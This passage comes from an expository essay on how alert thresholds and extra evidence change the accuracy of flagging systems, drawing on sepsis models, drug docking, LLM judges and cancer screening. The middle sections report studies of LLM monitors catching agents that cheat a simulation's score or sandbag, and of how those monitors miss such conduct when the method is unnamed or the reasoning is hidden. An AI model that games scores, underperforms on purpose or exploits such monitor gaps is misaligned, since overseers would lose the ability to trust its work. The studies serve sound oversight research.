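Often nobody knows the new base rate. Saerens and colleagues estimate it by starting with a guess and using it to adjust every score. The average adjusted probability becomes the next guess, and they repeat this until the estimate stops changing. They tested the method on artificial data with a model trained on equal numbers of two classes. When the true share of one class was 10%, the method estimated 14.7%, and the adjustment raised the share of correct decisions from 90.1% to 93.6%. Using the true base rate would have given 94.0%. An error of almost five percentage points did little harm in this test,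 but it would make the method useless for fraud that affects one payment in 10,000.

### Finding the cause of drift

The right fix depends on the cause. If the bank has connected more sources to its points system, the same payments get higher scores, and the bank needs a new threshold or a calibrated model. If only the mix of fraudulent and honest payments has changed, it needs the base-rate correction. But if honest customers in a new region behave in ways that looked fraudulent in the old one, it needs new training examples.

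The model behind the score can change too, when a supplier retrains or replaces it, so the old threshold is applied to a different scale. For example, an upgrade to one LLM judge changed its pass rates in a single day. An operator can check for this by saving some old inputs and scoring them again. If their scores have changed, so has the model; otherwise, the cause is in the new inputs.

### Sepsis alerts during the first Covid-19 wave

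Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. Epic Systems, an American maker of hospital record software, offers a model that gives each patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) studied alerts from the model's first version between November 2019 and April 2020. They counted an alert when a patient's score reached 6, at most once per patient per day, and lined up the hospitals' data by the date of each hospital's first Covid-19 case.

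| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts a day | Alerts per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9 |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9 |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15 |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21 |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23 |

From three weeks before the first case to three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%, while the threshold stayed at 6. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the hospital switched them off in April 2020.

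Wong and colleagues attribute the higher share of patients with alerts to cancelled operations and to the remaining patients being sicker. Cancellations alone cannot explain the rise. Even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, their absence would have raised the share only to 14% (953 alerts among 6,634 patients). The additional 410 alerts a day must have come from patients with higher scores than before. Between the second and third weeks, the number of patients fell by only 3% while alerts rose by 31%.

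The study did not measure accuracy, so it can't show that the alerts got worse. Covid-19 can itself cause sepsis, so precision may even have risen. The study also had no comparison group of hospitals without Covid-19. It does show that a fixed threshold can produce far more work within weeks, even though the hospitals had fewer patients. As Wong and colleagues note, even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short, and many hospitals had built their response around bacterial sepsis.

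### Later studies of the sepsis model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, the new version had higher precision at every site, ranging from 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version.

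But the score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at the University of Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Each health system had tuned the model, so the scores came from somewhat different models as well as different patients. A hospital that copied another's threshold could easily get far too many alerts or far too few.

The precision figures may be slightly too high because doctors saw the new model's alerts and may have responded by ordering tests and antibiotics, which are part of the study's definition of sepsis. This effect was probably small, since the rate of sepsis stayed about the same after the switch.

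In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested the untuned second version on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area, using a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends as a starting point. Based on their figures, it flagged about 1% of stays by patients under 34 and about 35% of stays by patients over 69. Sepsis was ten times as common in the older group, which by itself should have raised precision, but precision fell from 22.9% to 13.7% because the false-positive rate rose from 0.8% to 32.2%. If a hospital's patients got older, its list of alerts would get longer and less precise even with the same model, sources and threshold. The base-rate correction would not fix this, because older patients without sepsis get much higher scores than younger ones.

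Frequent scoring also gives each patient more chances to cross the threshold. When Tuttle and colleagues judged each stay once, by its highest relevant score, they found six false alerts for every true one. When they checked every hour whether an alert preceded sepsis within eight hours, they found 24. They then simulated silencing a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one, a common way to reduce the burden of alerts. This lowered the area under the ROC curve from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance, probably because early false alarms silenced later true ones.

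*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) examined a locally trained second version of the model on 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, another Boston health system. A score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk, and precision never exceeded 50% at any threshold. The threshold that best balanced sensitivity and false alarms was 9 for all visits but 18 for patients admitted through the emergency department. Calibration also depended on the definition of sepsis, because three official definitions gave base rates of 2.9%, 2.0% and 1.2% for the same visits.

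Dutta and colleagues found no drift over almost six months, so drift is not inevitable. However, they tracked the area under the ROC curve and a related measure of precision across all thresholds. Neither directly measures how many alerts a fixed threshold produces, and the area under the ROC curve can stay constant while the number of alerts rises.

### Ranked lists of fixed length

A system that always returns its top 100 cases cannot produce a longer list. As the pool of candidates grows, the score needed to get onto the list rises. If the best candidates have the highest scores, a larger pool also improves the list. But the list can get worse if an error gives a few bad candidates higher scores than any good one.

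Suppose one candidate in a million has such an error. A pool of 1 million contains about one, which takes up one of the list's 100 places. A pool of 10 million contains about ten, and a pool of 100 million contains enough to fill the list. Errors with frequency *r* can fill a list of length *N* once the pool is larger than *N*/*r*. Raising the threshold normally raises precision, but here it eventually lowers precision because only the errors have the very highest scores.

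Drug discovery offers a good test of this. Chemists use *docking* programs to estimate how well a molecule would fit into a protein, then make and test a few dozen or a few hundred of the best-scoring ones. The virtual libraries they search now hold close to 100 billion molecules that suppliers could make on demand. One search looked through 1.3 billion molecules for ones that bind to the sigma-2 receptor, a human protein. Over 98% of the top 100 had hydrogen atoms in the wrong place, which gave them falsely good scores. Such errors were almost absent among molecules ranked below the top 100,000.

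Even so, larger libraries have given better results. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) compared searches of 99 million and 1.7 billion molecules for drugs that block beta-lactamase, an enzyme that protects bacteria from antibiotics. The hit rate, or share of tested molecules that worked, was twice as high for the larger library, and the molecules were more potent. But the researchers tested 1,521 molecules from the larger library and only 44 from the smaller one, and they found hit rates became stable only after several hundred tests. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* also reports more potent molecules from a library of 2.6 billion than from one of 7 million, but with only 34 tests for the smaller library.

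In *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP*, Mailhot, Holland and colleagues (2026) extended the beta-lactamase search to a library of 13.2 billion molecules. Of the 241 molecules they tested, 37% worked, compared with 25% from the library of 1.7 billion. They concede that their growing experience with this enzyme may have helped.

These successes do not mean that the top of the list was reliable, because the chemists did not simply test the highest-ranked molecules. They filtered and chose from about 50,000 molecules, roughly the top one in 250,000. In the experience of Mailhot and colleagues, a cutoff near the top one in 100,000 works best, and errors start to appear among molecules ranked above the top one in a million. The top 241 molecules are the top one in about 4,000 of a million-molecule library, well outside that range, but the top one in 55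 million of a library of 13.2 billion.

Choosing molecules from a wider range of ranks limits how many tests are wasted on errors, without identifying which molecules are errors. If the top 1,000 molecules were all errors, testing the top 100 would find nothing. Taking 20 from the top 100, 20 from the next 900 and 60 from further down would waste only 40 tests. But if the top of the list were accurate, this approach would miss many of the best candidates.

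A second scoring method can remove errors if it does not make the same ones. *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024) describes a test of this on 128 high-ranking molecules from a beta-lactamase search. The researchers rescored the molecules with different physical calculations, which marked 39 as probable errors and 89 as plausible. None of the 39 worked, while 57% of the 89 did. With only 39 tests, the true hit rate among the rejected molecules could be as high as about 7%, but the second method clearly separated good candidates from bad ones near the top of the list, where the docking score had not.

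## Experiments that vary what an AI judge is shown

Unlike a points system, an LLM judge doesn't combine its sources by a rule that anyone can read. It takes in all the text in its prompt and produces a verdict, so the simplest way to learn how it uses an extra source is to keep the judge fixed, change its input and count its errors.

### The right document and a wrong one

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) ran many such comparisons in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*. Several used RAGTruth, a collection of answers that AI systems wrote from source material such as retrieved passages, and in which human annotators marked the errors. The judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to find the errors when given the answer alone, the answer with its source, or the answer with a source of the same length that belonged to a different answer. This mismatched text is a *placebo source*, a plausible but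 irrelevant input used to test whether extra material raises the number of flags by itself.

| Shown with the answer | Marked errors found | False complaints per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.7% | 12.4 |
| Another answer's source (placebo) | 76.1% | 20.9 |
| Its own source | 92.3% | 7.5 |

The counts are high partly because the researchers ran the judge three times on each answer and kept a complaint if any run produced it, which is an OR rule.

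With the true source, the judge found more errors and made fewer false complaints. The placebo contained nothing about the answer, yet the judge also found more errors with it, probably just by complaining more. If complaints identified errors independently of each other and the extra ones were no more accurate than the old ones, 69% more complaints would have raised the share of errors found from 61% to about 79%. The actual figure was 76%. This check is rough because it assumes that complaints rose as much on faulty answers as on error-free ones.

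The shares of errors found are less reliable than the counts of false complaints, because a small language model decided whether each complaint pointed at a marked error. On a larger sample, under a stricter matching method that looked for overlap with quoted text, the judge found 95% of the errors without the source and 92% with it. The counts of false complaints need no matching, since every complaint about an error-free answer is false. But the placebo figure comes from a single run with one judge on 50 error-free answers, and its baseline comes from 100 such answers.

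Another dataset, LLM-AggreFact, has a human label for every claim and so avoids the matching problem. On 1,100 of its claims, giving Gemini the relevant document raised the share of unsupported claims it caught from about 58% to about 74%. The share of supported claims it wrongly flagged fell from 43% to 15%.

Using a better judge did not make up for a missing document. Kumar and colleagues compared three judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad items flagged and the share of good items left alone. Guessing scores 50% on this measure. Claude Opus 4.8, whose list price is 10 to 17 times Gemini's, scored 58.7% without the document, while the worst of the three judges scored 77.5% with it.

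The authors work for a company, Hosho, and report many failures of their own theory, which treats a judge as a kind of control mechanism. Before the experiments, they wrote down 83 predictions in a private record. Of the 81 they tested, 50 were right about the direction of the effect, but only 32 met the numerical standard they had set. Most of the theory's quantitative predictions failed. For example, they wrongly expected the placebo to leave the share of errors found almost unchanged. Having the true source helped across several datasets, so that broad finding deserves more confidence than the theory or any single number.

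### A correct reference that causes false alarms

An accurate source on the right subject can still do harm. Kumar and colleagues had the same judge check 632 sentences from news summaries, about half of which contained an error. They gave it the original article, a correct summary written by a person, both or neither.

| Shown with the summary | Errors caught | Correct sentences flagged | Precision |
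|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 54% |
| Reference summary | 95% | 85% | 54% |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 74% |
| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 58% |

Adding the reference summary to the article removed most of the article's benefit. Axelsson's minimum test shows how little the summary contributed. Adding random flags to those of the article-only judge until 70% of the correct sentences were flagged would also have flagged 93% of the errors.

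Kumar and colleagues think the judge flags faithful sentences because the reference summary leaves out most of the article. When a sentence covers something the reference omits, the judge reports it as unsupported even if the article supports it. They suggest that the judge relied on the reference because comparing two short texts is easier than searching an article, but they did not test this.

Reference answers helped when each question had only one right answer. In a later exploratory test on 500 pairs of right and wrong answers, the judge's balanced accuracy was 64.5% with only the question and the answer under review, 85.2% with a supporting text added, and 91.9% with a reference answer added instead. Some of the reference answer's advantage is automatic, because a correct answer repeats it. But the judge also caught slightly more wrong answers with the reference answer than with the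 supporting text.

On the same kind of material, adding even just the question increased false alarms. When the judge saw only an answer, it caught about 78% of the wrong answers and flagged 20% of the correct ones. With the question added, it caught about 83% and flagged 54%. Randomly flagging more of the answers it had first left unflagged, until the false-positive rate reached 54%, would have caught about 87%. The researchers suspect that the question led the model to form its own answer and use that as a reference. The two prompts also differed in wording, so the question may not be the only cause.

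### How much of the source a judge needs

Kumar and colleagues then varied the amount of relevant material, using 166 RAGTruth answers. The judge in this test also had the question and a list of what counts as an error, so it made fewer false complaints than in the placebo test. With the full source, it found 92.7% of the errors and made 3.36 false complaints per error-free answer. With only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, it still found 90.8% of the errors and made 3.73 false complaints per error-free answer.

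Removing those sentences and leaving the other 89% of the source had a much larger effect on false alarms, which nearly tripled. The judge still found 87% of the errors. The remaining text was like a placebo, because it covered the right subject but lacked the sentences that would have confirmed the answer's claims.

In a separate test, adding two, five or ten irrelevant documents to the true source reduced the share of errors the judge found from 92.3% to 90.3%, 88.7% and 87.3%, respectively. Irrelevant text therefore did little harm as long as the relevant text was also there. Ten documents is not many for a large organisation, however, and the judge sometimes failed to use even a single source when it was long. On summaries of long documents, giving the judge the document raised balanced accuracy only from 68.9% to 70.0%.

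The form of the evidence also affected the results. When the researchers numbered the source sentences and required the judge to cite one for each complaint, false complaints fell from 3.36 to 2.88 and recall barely changed. When they replaced the source with another program's structured map of which sentences supported which claims, the judge found 97.9% of the errors but made 5.5 times as many false complaints.

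### Extra evidence for a weak monitor and a stronger one

Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, tested structured evidence on a harder problem. An AI agent handled orders in a simulation and could raise its visible score without doing the work properly. A monitor, meaning an LLM judge that checks another AI system's work, had to flag attempts to cheat the score without flagging honest failures. Kezendirane replayed each run in the simulation to establish what had happened, and found 14 runs with a cheating attempt and 35 honest failures.

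The monitors received either a full log of the agent's actions or the log plus a computer-generated list of what each action had changed. The list came from the log, so it added no new facts, but it made nearly decisive evidence easy to see. Kezendirane also tried two prompts, one that listed the forbidden actions and one that defined cheating by its effect on the score.

| Monitor and prompt | Evidence | Attempts caught (of 14) | Honest failures flagged (of 35) |
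|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, listed actions | Log | 10 | 10 |
| | Log and list of changes | 13 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, defined by effect | Log and list of changes | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, listed actions | Log | 10 | 1 |
| | Log and list of changes | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, defined by effect | Log | 11 | 3 |
| | Log and list of changes | 9 | 1 |

With the prompt that listed forbidden actions, the extra evidence doubled the small monitor's false alarms. Its catches rose from 10 to 13, but adding flags at random would have raised them to between 11 and 12, so the result is hardly distinguishable from chance. The stronger model could do nine in ten of the agent's tasks itself, compared with two in ten for the small one. With the extra evidence, it instead flagged fewer runs and missed more cheating.

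These samples are very small, and the effect on the small monitor did not always recur. In a set of 25 scripted cheating runs and 25 honest ones, the small monitor caught every cheating run with or without the list of changes, but adding the list raised its false alarms from 0 to 15. In a larger study with a different agent, the list made almost no difference. The small monitor flagged 46% of about 160 honest failures without it and 48% with it, and about a third of the fully successful runs either way. The list may therefore make the monitor more suspicious only in some kinds of case.

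The stronger model also did worse on the scripted runs. It flagged none of the 25 cheating runs, which used a method that no prompt named, although it usually described the agent's actions correctly. With one of the prompts, it flagged 7 of the 25 honest runs. The small monitor flagged all 25 cheating runs, but its explanations cited things the agent had not done, so a reviewer who checked them might well have dismissed true alarms.

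A program with two rules caught all 14 attempts in the original sample and flagged one honest failure. Kezendirane wrote the rules to match the definitions used for labelling, so this success was expected. The result still confirms that the log contained enough information to separate the two kinds of run almost perfectly, so the small monitor's errors came from how it used the evidence.

### Stricter instructions with no new data

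The table also shows that changing the prompt can matter more than changing the evidence. With the same log and list of changes, switching prompts cut the small monitor's catches from 13 to 4 and its false alarms from 20 to 0. This makes it hard to measure the effect of a new source, because a new source usually comes with new instructions for using it.

Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, isolated the effect of instructions in a study of legal citations. The models had to decide whether a cited page supported the claim a lawyer or judge had made. Verma created errors by changing the page number so that the citation pointed to a different page of the same case. The models received the text of the cited page. In a second test, they received the same text with a stricter prompt, which told them to check that any quoted words appeared on the page, to ask whether that specific page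 supported the claim, and not to say the page stated something unless it did. The prompt also included one example of a wrong page.

Verma tested 14 model configurations on court opinions and on legal briefs. In every comparison, the stricter prompt raised both the share of wrong pages caught, by 7 to 36 percentage points, and the share of valid citations flagged, by 1 to 25 points. On court opinions, for example, GPT-4.1 caught 66% of the wrong pages instead of 38%, but its false-positive rate rose from 11% to 23%. If 2% of citations were wrong in this way, its precision would fall from about 6.5% to 5.6%.

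Verma concludes that the instructions made the models more sceptical in general but no more selective. That is fair for most of the models. At any fixed base rate, precision falls or stays about level in 25 of the 28 comparisons. The models caught more wrong pages than they would have by flagging extra pages at random, but so would any useful detector with a lowered threshold. The exceptions are Claude Opus 4.6 on both kinds of document and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on briefs. On court opinions, the share of wrong pages Opus caught rose from 37% to 52%, while its false-positive rate rose only from 4.1% to 5.1%. The instructions may have made those models read the page more carefully.

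Extended reasoning worked better than stricter instructions, and it made the judge more accurate without any new data. With the original prompt and the same pages, GPT-5.4 caught 60% of the wrong pages in court opinions when it used extended reasoning, up from 49%, and its false-positive rate fell from 15.6% to 13.1%.

Legal analysts agreed with this study's labels in 84% to 88% of the cases they checked, so some pages labeled wrong may have supported the claim. Labeling errors affect the absolute figures more than the comparison between prompts, because Verma tested both prompts on the same citations.

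Instructions can also reduce false alarms. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, giving the judge a list of what counts as an error reduced false complaints by about 3.6 per error-free answer. The list narrowed what the judge could complain about, whereas Verma's prompt gave the models more reasons to reject a citation.

### Cases where access helped

Some evidence about an AI agent's behaviour exists only in its reasoning trace, the text it writes while working towards an answer. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested how much seeing these traces helps monitors. It assembled 10,919 records of agents working on software and research tasks, and used the 2,690 that people had reviewed. The monitors looked for cheating and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly), both with and without the reasoning traces.

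Hiding the reasoning traces made little difference to the detection of cheating but made sandbagging, or deliberate failure, harder to detect. According to METR, this is because cheating leaves evidence in the agent's code, while sandbagging can look exactly like an honest mistake unless the reasoning is visible. When shown the traces where available, the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the misconduct at a false-positive rate of 5%.

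How much a monitor gains from seeing a model's reasoning is uncertain. METR calls access to reasoning "key" for detecting sandbagging, but elsewhere in the same report describes the loss without it as a "slight dip". The sandbagging examples were also artificial. METR told a model to underperform, and the model's reasoning often stated that intention openly, even after another model edited out references to the instruction. Some of the behaviours METR counted could appear only in the reasoning, so monitors that could read it were guaranteed some advantage. For cheating, METR had only a few examples with visible reasoning. Researchers have since run newer models on the same dataset.

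METR also told the monitor which model had produced the record, and this did not change its ability to detect sandbagging. Kumar and colleagues' judge, by contrast, did worse when given the placebo, which was also information it could not use.

The clearest gains come from software security. Companies scan their code with programs that look for known patterns of weakness, and most of the warnings can be false. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) tested how well AI agents could tell which warnings were real when they could open any file in the project. One test used 50 warnings from recent open-source projects. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4 identified 21 of the 22 false warnings and wrongly dismissed one of the 28 real ones. The same model identified only 8 of the false warnings when it was given a single prompt that included the file the warning concerned.

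Xiong and Zhang then gave the single-prompt version all the files that the successful agent had opened, but it still identified only 8 of the 22. The agent had done better by searching in steps. It read the suspicious line, worked out what would show the warning to be false and then looked for that. For example, when a scanner reported that a variable was never used, the agent searched the rest of the file and found where the program used it. The agent also had more opportunity to reason, so its gain may be due as much to reasoning, like GPT-5.4's improvement on legal citations, as to better access to data.

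Access to the repository did not help every model. On a larger set of artificial test programs, DeepSeek Chat flagged 11.2% of the harmless programs with a single prompt and 13.1% as an agent. In all 145 cases where the single prompt was right and the agent was wrong, the agent had called a harmless program vulnerable. It had often reported some other possible weakness instead of checking the warning it was given. On the same programs, Claude flagged 23.0% of the harmless ones with a single prompt and 6.3% as an agent with the same tools.

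### When a source clears too much

Shortening the list of warnings can also remove warnings about real weaknesses. The Claude agent that did well on harmless programs dismissed 314 of the 1,411 real weaknesses in the same test set, or 22%. It dismissed about 1% of the cases where an attacker could tamper with a database query, but 77% of those involving weak encryption. Xiong and Zhang suggest that it sometimes treated such warnings as advice about good practice, or assumed protections that did not exist.

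In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) deliberately produced a similar loss. They used internet technical standards, in which newer documents regularly replace older ones. A judge had to spot answers that cited a replaced standard. It had the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new documents and, in some conditions, an entry from a record of replacements.

With a correct record, four judges each caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faulty citations, compared with 31 to 46 from the texts alone. They also raised fewer false alarms about citations of older standards that a newer document had amended but not replaced. Each judge wrongly flagged 6 to 9 of 48 such citations without the record, but with it three judges flagged none and the fourth flagged 4.

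The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 replaced standards as still in force. The judges were given the same texts as before but now missed many faults they had caught without the record.

| Judge | Faults caught from the texts alone (of 24) | With the incomplete record | With the incomplete record and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
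| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

The record's false statement was only part of the problem. The judges did little better when the entry said only that no replacement was recorded, which was true. A warning that the record might be incomplete restored most of the correct flags for three of the judges, but also their false alarms. Gemini again flagged 6 of the 48 amended standards and GPT-5.5 flagged 8, the same numbers as when they saw only the texts. They seem to have either trusted the record or ignored it, when it would have been best to weigh it against the texts.

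### What separates the two groups

The amount of material does not explain why some sources helped and others only produced more flags. A ninth of the relevant source worked almost as well as all of it, and giving a model every file that a successful agent had opened did not improve the results.

Whether the source can settle a case in either direction explains the results better. A judge with the true source can find the sentence that supports a claim and drop its objection. With the wrong source or a reference summary, it can find no support for many true claims and tends to flag them. A repository can show that a warning is false, and a reasoning trace can show that a failure was deliberate. Shah and colleagues' incomplete record could not settle the 24 cases missing from it, but the judges took the lack of an entry as proof that a standard was still in force. A gap in a source can therefore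 lead a judge to flag more cases or fewer, depending on what the judge takes the gap to mean.

A judge's ability also affects how well it uses the evidence it has. Kezendirane's small monitor raised more false alarms when given evidence that could have settled nearly every case, and DeepSeek lost accuracy with the same tools that helped Claude. The results for Claude Opus 4.8 show that ability does not make up for a missing document.

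Some of the contrast also comes from how researchers designed the tests. Xiong and Zhang's agents reviewed only warnings that a scanner had already raised, so nothing they read could add to the list. METR compared its monitors mainly by the area under the ROC curve, which can hide a rise in flags at a fixed threshold.

None of these studies gave the same placebo to both a weak judge and a strong one. Kumar and colleagues tested theirs on one inexpensive model, and the best current models may be harder to mislead with irrelevant text. But GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro performed worse with an incomplete record, which is a reason not to assume that they are.

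## Medical screening studies that add a test

Cancer screening studies are much larger than the experiments on AI judges, with thousands of participants and sometimes more than 100,000. They can also determine more reliably who has cancer, because they follow everyone in a defined population, such as women of a certain age in one region, for a year or more, so most of the cancers that a test missed are eventually found. Some of these studies assign the extra test at random, so the groups should be alike in other respects.

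Even with follow-up, a slow-growing cancer that no test flagged can stay undetected for years, because doctors mostly investigate only people with positive results. Researchers use the number of *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed between one screening and the next, as a sign of what screening missed.

With figures like these, one can calculate how many extra false positives an added test causes for each extra cancer it finds. This ratio covers only the new flags, unlike precision, which also includes the old ones.

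### Ultrasound and MRI added to mammography

Mammograms miss many tumours in women with dense breasts, because dense tissue and tumours both look white. ACRIN 6666, a trial in women at higher risk of breast cancer, tested whether ultrasound could find these missed tumours. Every woman had both tests, and the radiologists read each one without seeing the result of the other. *Combined Screening With Ultrasound and Mammography* (Berg et al., 2008) reports the first round. Of 2,637 women, 40 had cancer. Mammography alone led to 84 recommendations for a biopsy, 19 of them for women with cancer. The two tests together led to 276 recommendations, 31 of them for women with cancer.

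Adding ultrasound to mammography found 12 more cancers and caused 180 more false alarms, or 15 for each extra cancer. Precision fell from 22.6% to 11.2% because a suspicious result on either test was in effect enough for a biopsy (the OR rule), and because mammography had already found about half of the cancers. Yet the two tests together were much better than mammography alone at distinguishing women with cancer from women without it, and the area under the ROC curve rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Picking another 192 women at random instead of using ultrasound would have found only one or two more cancers.

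*Screening with magnetic resonance imaging, mammography and ultrasound* reports that, over all three annual rounds, mammography alone found 33 cancers, ultrasound alone found 32, and both tests found another 26. Flagging a case only when both tests were positive would have missed 65 of these 91 cancers, and might have improved precision only modestly. In *Risk stratification by ultrasound and mammography for screen-detected non-palpable breast cancer*, a study of Chinese women, precision was 35% when both tests were positive and about 22% when only one was.

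The number of false positives for each extra cancer found varies a great deal between studies. *The Role of Ultrasound in Screening Dense Breasts* describes a 2001 study in which Kaplan and colleagues gave ultrasound to 1,862 women with dense breasts and normal mammograms. *Screening with magnetic resonance imaging, mammography and ultrasound* reports on 2,995 women in Poland, mostly at ordinary risk, who had MRI scans in addition to mammography and ultrasound.

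| Women screened | Added test | Extra cancers | Extra biopsies without cancer | Per extra cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACRIN 6666, first round | Ultrasound | 12 | 180 | 15 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Ultrasound | 6 | 51 | 8.5 |
| Polish women | MRI | 2 | 62 | 31 |

The first two rows are based on the biopsies doctors recommended, and the last is based on an assumed one biopsy per cancer. With numbers this small, the difference between 8.5 and 15 may be due to chance.

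MRI can find far more cancers than it did in Poland. In ACRIN 6666, 612 women had an MRI scan at the end of the trial, after the same two tests, and it found nine more cancers, or 15 per 1,000 women. The 5,319 Polish scans found 0.4 per 1,000. Most of that gap must come from the difference in base rates. At $155 a scan, each extra cancer in Poland cost about $400,000 to find, excluding biopsies.

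Finding more cancers is useful only if some of them would have done harm. A Japanese randomised trial gives some evidence that some would. *Dense breasts and women's health* reports that among 11,390 participants, adding ultrasound raised sensitivity from 71% to 93% and cut interval cancers from 2 per 1,000 to 0.5. The fall in interval cancers suggests that ultrasound caught tumours that were growing. However, more women had to come back for further tests.

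ACRIN 6666 was not designed to measure deaths. *Historical Origins for the Overestimation of Mammographic Sensitivity* argues that finding tumours with ultrasound should save lives at a similar rate to finding them with mammography, because the tumours are similar in size, grade and spread. This is plausible, but it is inferred from the tumours' characteristics.

### Repeating a test and running several

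Repeated screening applies the OR rule over time, because a false alarm on any of a person's many tests leads to further investigation. The Prostate, Lung, Colorectal and Ovarian (PLCO) trial enrolled 154,807 Americans aged 55 to 74 between 1993 and 2001 (*Longitudinal characterization of mosaic chromosomal alterations*). Croswell and colleagues (2009) studied 68,436 of those assigned to screening in *Cumulative Incidence of False-Positive Results in Repeated, Multimodal Cancer Screening*. Each could have up to 14 tests for these four cancers over three years.

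After 14 tests, a man had a 60% chance of at least one false positive and a woman a 49% chance. The chance of having an invasive procedure because of a false positive was 29% for men and 22% for women. Fourteen independent tests, each with a false-positive rate of only 6.4%, would produce the 60% figure for men.

Repeating even a fairly good test increases the share of people who get at least one false positive. *The cumulative false-positive rate in colorectal cancer screening* models a stool test for hidden blood, taken every two years between the ages of 50 and 74. With a false-positive rate of 2%, about 18% of people who were healthy at 50 would have at least one false positive by 74. Testing every year would raise this share to about 30%. With testing every two years, the share would be about 40% if the false-positive rate were 5%, and more than half if it were 8%.

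The harm from a false positive depends on what doctors do next. *Age-Based Screening for Lung Cancer Surveillance in the US* estimates that American breast screening produces 3.3 million false positives a year and bowel screening 2.1 million. But the bowel false positives lead to more medical complications, about 3,200 compared with about 500, largely because follow-up often involves removing growths from the bowel. *Estimating the lifetime risk of a false positive screening test result* notes that false positives can also make people less likely to attend their next screening. A test that produces too many false positives may therefore cause later cancers to be missed.

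Repeated testing can also remove false alarms if doctors use the old results to interpret the new ones. *Effects of low dose computed tomography (LDCT) on lung cancer screening* collects figures from trials of CT scans for lung cancer. These scans often show small lumps, or nodules, most of which are harmless.

| Trial and scan | People scanned | Cancers found | False positives | False positives per cancer |
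|---|---|---|---|---|
| American trial (NLST), first scan | 26,309 | 270 | 6,921 | 26 |
| American trial, a year later | 24,715 | 168 | 6,733 | 40 |
| German trial (LUSI), first scan | 2,028 | 24 | 428 | 18 |
| German trial, a year later | 1,892 | 11 | 79 | 7 |

The second scan found fewer cancers in both trials because the first had already found many. But in the German trial, false positives fell much faster than cancers, probably because radiologists could dismiss a nodule that had not grown since the year before. The American trial still counted such nodules as positive in its second round. An earlier scan can provide evidence against cancer as well as for it, and the two trials differed in how much they used it to rule out cases.

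The screening in the American trial nevertheless cut deaths from lung cancer by about 20% compared with screening by chest X-ray. Flags can be well worth checking even when 96% of them are false, if the few true cases are treatable and would otherwise be fatal.

### Software that marks mammograms

From the late 1990s, American clinics bought computer-aided detection software, which marked suspicious spots on mammograms. The radiologist read the image first and then checked the marks, which could prompt her to look again at something she had passed over. The lack of a mark was not supposed to make her drop a suspicion of her own.

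*Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) covered 429,345 mammograms from 43 clinics, seven of which adopted computer-aided detection software during the study. At those seven, the false-positive rate rose from 9.8% to 12.8%, and the number of biopsies rose by about a fifth. The number of cancers found barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. The area under the ROC curve fell from 0.919 to 0.871, so the radiologists had become worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue, which a lower threshold alone would not explain. The study was not randomised and only seven clinics adopted the software, but the increase in false positives was large.

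MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned over 100,000 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, AI software marked suspicious spots and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it (Lund University, 2026). According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the standard group, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do in the AI group.

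*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results, which added two years of follow-up. Sensitivity was 6.7 percentage points higher with the software, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, but the rates make it unlikely that the lighter workload led to many missed cancers.

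Non-randomised studies of recent software mostly agree. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives results from Denmark's national programme and from PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compares Google's software with the first radiologist to read each of 115,973 old mammograms from English clinics.

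| Software | Cancers found per 1,000, without and with | False positives per 1,000, without and with | Extra false positives per extra cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
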